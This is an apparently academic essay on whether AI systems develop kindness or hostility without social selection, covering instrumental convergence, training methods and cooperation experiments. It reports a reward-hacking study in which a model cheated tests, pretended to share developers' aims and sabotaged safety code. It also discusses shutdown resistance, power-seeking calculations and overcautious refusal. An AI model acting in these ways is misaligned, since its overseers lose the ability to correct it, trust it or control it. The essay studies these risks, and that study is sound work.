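Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So neither of the first two claims establishes the one after it.

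Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis in 2021. They proved that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which gives it a choice of three others. If the four outcomes have different rewards and every assignment of those rewards is equally likely, shutdown is best in one case out of four.

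Thorstad objects that this does little to predict what an actual agent will do, because an actual agent follows its own goals, not a random rearrangement of them. He also shows that the count changes if shutdown instead leads to a permanent "Dreamland" with ten harmless outcomes, such as different ways of counting sheep. The best of the 13 outcomes would then be in Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, counting outcomes does not predict its behaviour.

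In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner himself wrote that the participants should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or to result from training. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but thinks it may predict little unless we know an agent's goals, because it is not always clear which option gives the agent more power. He finds the thesis more informative for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such agents also have the least to fear from retaliation.

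### What consistency requires

If AI systems lack our vices because they did not evolve, they should also lack our evolved virtues, unless they acquire those virtues another way. Zador and LeCun can accept this, since they expect people to set the systems' goals and LeCun wants designers to add safeguards. But then the absence of a drive for dominance is only part of their case for safety, and the rest depends on how well those safeguards work.

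Pinker has more difficulty with a scenario he considers in which an AI system controlling the water level behind a dam floods a town because it does not care about the people there. He dismisses such scenarios partly because he regards the ability to balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence. But a system can balance the water level against people's lives only if it values both. Intelligence would let it predict the drownings but, by Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something, would not give it a reason to prevent them.

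A pessimist who denies that AI systems inherit kindness cannot assume that they inherit malice. If they inherit neither, the natural prediction is that they are indifferent to us, and the danger has to come from what they would do as a means to their goals. Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that AI is unlikely to care about us is consistent with this prediction. But their pessimism then depends heavily on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objections apply to it.

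The argument from missing social selection can answer part of Thorstad's objection. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other things, including other people. An AI system without such concerns would have one less reason not to pursue power that it found useful. It would still need an opportunity, and a goal that taking power would serve better than cooperation.

### What human text passes on

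Language models complicate both positions because they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. Human writing records generosity and forgiveness, but also feuds, boasting, jealousy and contempt for foreigners. A model that learns to predict this writing has to represent all of it. Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems did not go through natural selection is true of such a model, but it does not rule out that the model learned from people who did.

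Models do not necessarily learn kindness and hostility equally from text. People write more about some motives than others, and developers filter the training text and later train models against insults and threats. Sofroniew and colleagues found, for example, that post-training made a "spiteful" vector less active. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model had learned the moral objection, but not that the objection would restrain it if it were pursuing faster cancer research.

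A habit learned from text could also look like instrumental reasoning. A model might resist replacement because it has inferred that it cannot finish its task if it is replaced, or because it is imitating how people and fictional machines respond to threats. Developers would need to know which, because changing the model's goal might remove the first cause but not the second.

### Could AI groups turn against people?

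Hostile drives could also arise later, through competition among AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) considers group selection, in which groups whose members cooperate outcompete groups whose members do not. He argues that groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that also included people, unless the people added something of value. Group selection would then make AI systems kind to one another and vicious towards outsiders, including people.

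Choi and Bowles's model supports part of this argument. In their model, selection within a group favours tolerance because tolerant members gain from peaceful contact with other groups. If people had nothing to offer AI systems, there would be no such gains, and selection within an AI group would no longer favour tolerance towards people. Conflict could still benefit the group if people held resources it could use.

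But the model gives reasons to doubt that AI systems would unite against people. Choi and Bowles found fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths when groups were larger or more people moved between them, because both made groups more alike. AI developers copy one another's designs, and rival firms may use the same AI model, which could have a similar effect. Competing groups might also contain both people and AI systems, as firms and armies do now. Any hostility would then target the rival group, and a group's AI systems could still favour its human members while those people remained useful.

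Group selection also requires successful groups to leave more copies of their members' traits, and for now developers decide which systems to copy. Boudry thinks superintelligent systems might well evolve a "lust for dominance" if they ever competed and reproduced outside developers' control. Zador and LeCun's reassurance would not apply to those systems, because they would have gone through natural selection.

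## Can AI systems acquire prosocial dispositions without social selection?

Even if social selection made people kind, something else might make an AI system kind. The third premise of the argument from missing social selection, that nothing else in training has this effect, would then be false. The main candidates are learning from human writing, training on a description of good character, rewards for benefiting others, and the system's own moral reasoning. None of them requires other agents to choose, punish or gossip about the system.

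### What human text can teach

In pretraining, a network assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, −log p. The error is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Suppose a story describes a woman who finds a stranger's wallet and starts knocking on doors. A network will predict the next lines better if it represents what an honest person would do. Nobody rewards the network for returning wallets, but it learns from text written by people whose ancestors faced social selection.

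A language model that plays a helpful assistant can also continue a story about a thief. Post-training makes the assistant far more likely than other characters, so the model's consideration for people may come from playing a considerate character.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees an important difference between AI training and evolution. Natural selection could not directly give people the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its development, so its motives are more likely to be built around them. He is also somewhat encouraged by how well simple training methods have worked, including in situations that training did not cover. But he accepts that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

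### When outcome-based training follows

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further, which can change what it learned. The formula that Shapira and colleagues analysed, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(βr), can be used to estimate roughly when this happens. Suppose a model acts considerately 90 percent of the time and callously the other 10 percent. If both actions earn the same reward, the considerate share stays at 90 percent. If the callous action earns 1 point more, the considerate share falls to about 55 percent with β = 2 and about 6 percent with β = 5. Outcome-based training therefore has little direct effect on consideration in mathematics problems, where being considerate doesn't change the score, but a strong effect wherever it lowers the score.

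However, what a model learns from one kind of task can affect how it behaves on others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program can exit early in a way that makes the checker record a pass. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

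The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of attempts on one test. Training with human feedback on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

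Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also removed most of the misbehaviour elsewhere, although the model still cheated.

That last result suggests that the meaning of the cheating mattered as well as the reward for it. In human writing, people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding a forbidden trick may strengthen a generally dishonest character. When the trick is permitted, an honest character can use it too. If this explanation is right, a disposition learned from human text can be broad but easy to damage. The researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and supplied the hints, so the experiment shows that the damage can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

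Byrnes describes a more general problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* for a future AI system that, like the brain, learns beliefs and desires through separate processes. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a belief, while discovering that a new activity is pleasant creates a desire. The longer the process for learning desires runs, the more closely the system's desires fit its reward, including any mistakes in how the developers defined that reward.

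He tries to explain why human compassion does not wear away like this. In his theory, the brain has innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch, which train another detector to recognise signs of a person. The trained detector learns only when someone is physically present, but it still responds to thoughts of people at other times. A person can therefore harm a distant stranger and go unpunished without gradually losing the ability to feel compassion for strangers. Standard outcome-based training has no comparable protection, because every rewarded attempt can change the parameters behind the model's considerate behaviour.

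A system that understood its own training could protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes compares this to never trying cigarettes for fear of addiction. But a system with bad desires could protect them the same way.

### Do reasoning models share less?

If outcome-based training weakens generosity learned from text, models that have had more of this training should share less. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 are a natural test because developers rely heavily on outcome-based training to produce them.

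*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. Each model played 100 single-round games of several kinds. In the public goods game, four players each decided whether to contribute to a shared pool, which was doubled and divided equally among them. Each unit contributed therefore produced 2 for the group but returned only 0.5 to the contributor.

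| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

In another game, where one player decided how much to give away, every reasoning version gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart. Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games, in which groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

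In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these powers. Each copy also had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to its group. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

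Four non-reasoning models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time, and no non-reasoning model ever contributed that few. But o3-mini, at its medium setting, always joined the group with rewards and punishments and contributed about 11 tokens. Two of the five reasoning configurations were run only once.

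These results do not show that outcome-based training removed a concern for others. The models may instead have cooperated less because they deliberated more. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent. Its parameters had not changed, so further training could not have caused the fall. The prompts may have caused part of it, since in one trial the steps GPT-4o generated for itself ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". Switching reasoning on changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation very little.

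Alternatively, the earlier cooperation may never have been a stable disposition. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng et al., 2026) tested models on a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Even in this game, older non-reasoning models did not cooperate consistently, while newer reasoning models almost always did. Some of the older models' choices may therefore have reflected a poor grasp of the payoffs more than generosity.

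*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation without explicit reasoning can also be unstable. In its public goods game, Meta's Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when given no record of past play, but only about 70 percent of the time when given a record of 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated fully in both cases.

Another problem with comparing old and new models is that developers change several things at once. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations of models they compared also differed in size, training data, human-feedback procedures and safety training.

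Newer models do not show a general shift toward selfishness. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, and mostly responded to a partner's strategy and reputation. In the last round, behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, though even steady cooperation to the end could be a habit.

A better test would start with one pretrained model, give outcome-based training to some copies but not others, and then have all of them reason for the same length of time. It should also include decisions that affect someone's work or welfare, because a model may treat a game about points as a puzzle with a correct answer.

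### Training character directly

Developers can also describe the character they want and train a model to behave accordingly. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against written principles and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised replies, then reward it for replies that a model judges to follow the principles better. This makes the described behaviour more likely without any pressure from partners or rivals, but the model could still behave that way from a different motive than the one described.

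Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far direct training can change behaviour across ten alignment failures, including deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method was used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy replies from a stronger model or see any test questions.

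The researchers measured each improvement by how much of the remaining gap it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers combined results from several tests using the geometric mean, so a method scored above zero only if it improved behaviour on all of them.

The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly improved behaviour in longer simulated conversations. They beat single proposals from 28 human researchers, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that training needs variety to produce a disposition rather than a response to one kind of question.

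About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own outputs. The model could often already produce the better behaviour, and training made it more common. This fits the view that models can acquire a disposition from human text and that later training can strengthen it.

The agents also found methods for a much stronger model. Starting from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 raised its alignment score to 65 percent with about 2,400 training examples. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data.

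Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important omission for the argument from missing social selection, which is about how outcome-based training affects a system's motives. Most of the ten failures are also forms of misconduct, and a model could avoid all ten without ever giving up anything for someone else's benefit.

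### Paying for benefit to others

Developers can also include other parties' gains in a system's reward. Piche and colleagues' shared reward did this, and it made agents help one another without any pressure from their partners. In a game, the partner's score is the benefit itself, but outside games developers have to measure how someone's life has gone, and training will strengthen any behavior that raises the measurement, whether or not it helps the person.

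Suppose a tutoring system earns reward for its pupils' exam marks, and teaching raises the average mark by 10 points while leaking the questions raises it by 30. Training will favour leaking unless the developers detect it. In a more extreme example from Byrnes, a system gets positive feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who provide it. If the reward instead depended on signs of happiness, a system might force people to show them.

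Better measurement, such as a surprise exam a year later, would help by penalising leaking, but the developer would have to wait a year for the result. The system might also learn to value the exam result itself instead of the pupil's education. Valuing either would lead to the same behaviour until the system found a way to improve one without the other.

### Can reasoning lead to morality?

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system will work out for itself that it should treat others well. They can point to Peter Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* that people have gradually extended moral concern from their family and tribe to other nations and races. Hendrycks replies that AI systems would be safe for this reason only if three premises were all true:

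1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AI systems apply them.
3. AI systems that know about morality will act on it.

Hendrycks thinks any or all of these could be true but that relying on all three would be folly. Even if each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are would be only about 51 percent.

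Philosophers have long disagreed about the first premise, and neither side has a decisive argument. But moral reasoning might help even if there are no moral truths to discover. A system that already cared about its users could notice that other people can suffer in the same way, and extend its concern to them for consistency. This would not explain where the initial concern came from.

Hendrycks tests the second premise against familiar moral theories. A powerful system that maximised total pleasure might replace people with AI systems that produce more pleasure from the same resources. One that followed Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or lie to people but do little for their welfare. Rawls asked people to choose rules for society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Hendrycks objects that they rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow, and AI systems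 might leave humans out in the same way. In everyday cases, these theories mostly lead to the same conclusion, that it is wrong to rob or injure people, but their conclusions differ more on large changes to the world, which only a powerful system could make.

The third premise conflicts with ordinary experience, since people often know what is right and do something else. A person can also understand a moral theory without accepting it. The experiments with reasoning models weakly support this objection, because more deliberation often made the models less cooperative. But those models were reasoning about points, and nobody had asked them what was morally right. The results show that reasoning can help a system pursue self-interest as easily as morality, depending on the system's goal.

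### Do safe motives have to resemble ours?

None of these methods reliably produces human-like concern, but Carlsmith argues that AI systems may be safe without it. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI systems will have strange, inhuman motives and that a powerful system acting on them would destroy everything people value.

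He finds it plausible that the motives will be strange. He also accepts that a powerful enough system pursuing slightly wrong goals for the long-term future could create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power.

A system with the goal of minimising lies might tell one lie now to prevent five later, whereas a system with a constraint against lying would refuse to tell that lie, because the constraint applies only to its present action. Carlsmith thinks instruction-following should work like this constraint, so that a system follows its current instructions even if they lead to its being shut down and unable to follow any more.

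He imagines an AI system motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such a system may still be honest wherever its honesty matters. Two honest people can also disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in ordinary life. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many recognise cats reliably enough to be useful.

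A small error in a concept matters less when a system uses the concept to rule out actions than when it searches for the action that fits the concept best. Suppose a system wrongly approves one dishonest plan in every 1,000. The chance of this mistake is 0.1 percent if the system considers a single typical plan, but a search through a million plans will turn up about 1,000 wrongly approved ones, and one of them may well score highest.

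Yudkowsky and Soares expect that among an AI system's many preferences, at least one will be open-ended enough to make more power useful. Carlsmith replies that other motives could outweigh this preference. A simple formula based on his framework shows how. Let S be the value to the system of its best permitted option and G the value of the power it could seize. The attempt succeeds with probability p, failure brings a loss of F, and K is the system's aversion to the actions involved. The system tries to seize power when

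pG − (1 − p)F − K > S

With G = 10, F = 5, K = 2 and S = 5, a 60 percent chance of success gives the attempt a value of 2, so the system keeps to its permitted option.

### When a system becomes more capable

The main objection is that these motives may be enough only while the system's abilities are limited. In the example, raising the chance of success to 95 percent gives the attempt a value of 7.25, so the system tries to seize power even though its motives have not changed. With K = 6, even certain success would be worth only 4, and the system would still refuse. But a more capable system might find a plan to which its aversion does not apply. If it refuses to lie, for example, it might find a way to seize power without lying. K would then be 0, and a plan with a 95 percent chance of success would be worth 9.25. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

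Making the aversion extremely strong has drawbacks too. A system that must never risk breaking a rule may refuse useful work because almost any action carries some small risk. Carlsmith therefore expects constraints to need a finite weight, high enough to outweigh the appeal of power but low enough to leave the system useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because its intelligence would give it new options. They compare this with contraception, which let people have sex without reproducing and so revealed that their desires did not match the outcome natural selection had favoured. Similarly, schmonesty could match honesty until new technology created cases where the two differ.

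Carlsmith replies that a change in circumstances need not be so large. Developers could increase a system's abilities only while it has no way to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before using it for anything important. He also argues that current models have handled unfamiliar situations fairly well, so strange motives do not always lead to bad behaviour in new cases.

But he does not extend this confidence to superintelligence. He thinks it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power if they have strange drives, and that people should try very hard to avoid doing so. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which developers can still restrict and supervise, and wants to use them to find safer ways to build their successors.

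This plan depends on the quality of those systems' research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no system sabotages the work. Much alignment research lacks a clear test of success, so AI systems doing it could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests partly to avoid this problem, so their success does not show that AI agents could do the harder research Carlsmith has in mind.

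### Care, rules and deference

Carlsmith's proposal separates safety from concern for others. A system that cares about people gives weight to their interests. A rule-following system avoids certain actions, and a deferential system does what its operator wants. All three may behave alike in ordinary work, but they differ when, for example, an AI agent needs a server that is still running another team's job.

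| Situation | Agent that cares about the other team | Agent that follows rules | Agent that defers to its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company rule protects running jobs, and the operator supports it | waits | waits | waits |
| No rule covers the case, and the operator has given no instruction | waits | may stop the job | asks the operator |
| No rule covers the case, and the operator orders it to stop the job | objects or refuses | stops the job | stops the job |
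| The operator tries to shut the agent down while it is saving the other team's work | may resist | shuts down if a rule requires it | shuts down |

Rule-following can protect people who have no power over the system, but only in cases the rules cover. Deference lets operators correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it gives other people no protection from a malicious or careless operator.

Care covers more cases than either, but it can make an agent harder to correct. An agent that cares about the other team has a reason to resist a shutdown that would destroy the team's work. Carlsmith expects that even a system with perfect long-term goals might seize power, because it could do more good in control. Developers who gave a system concern for others might therefore still want it to accept correction.
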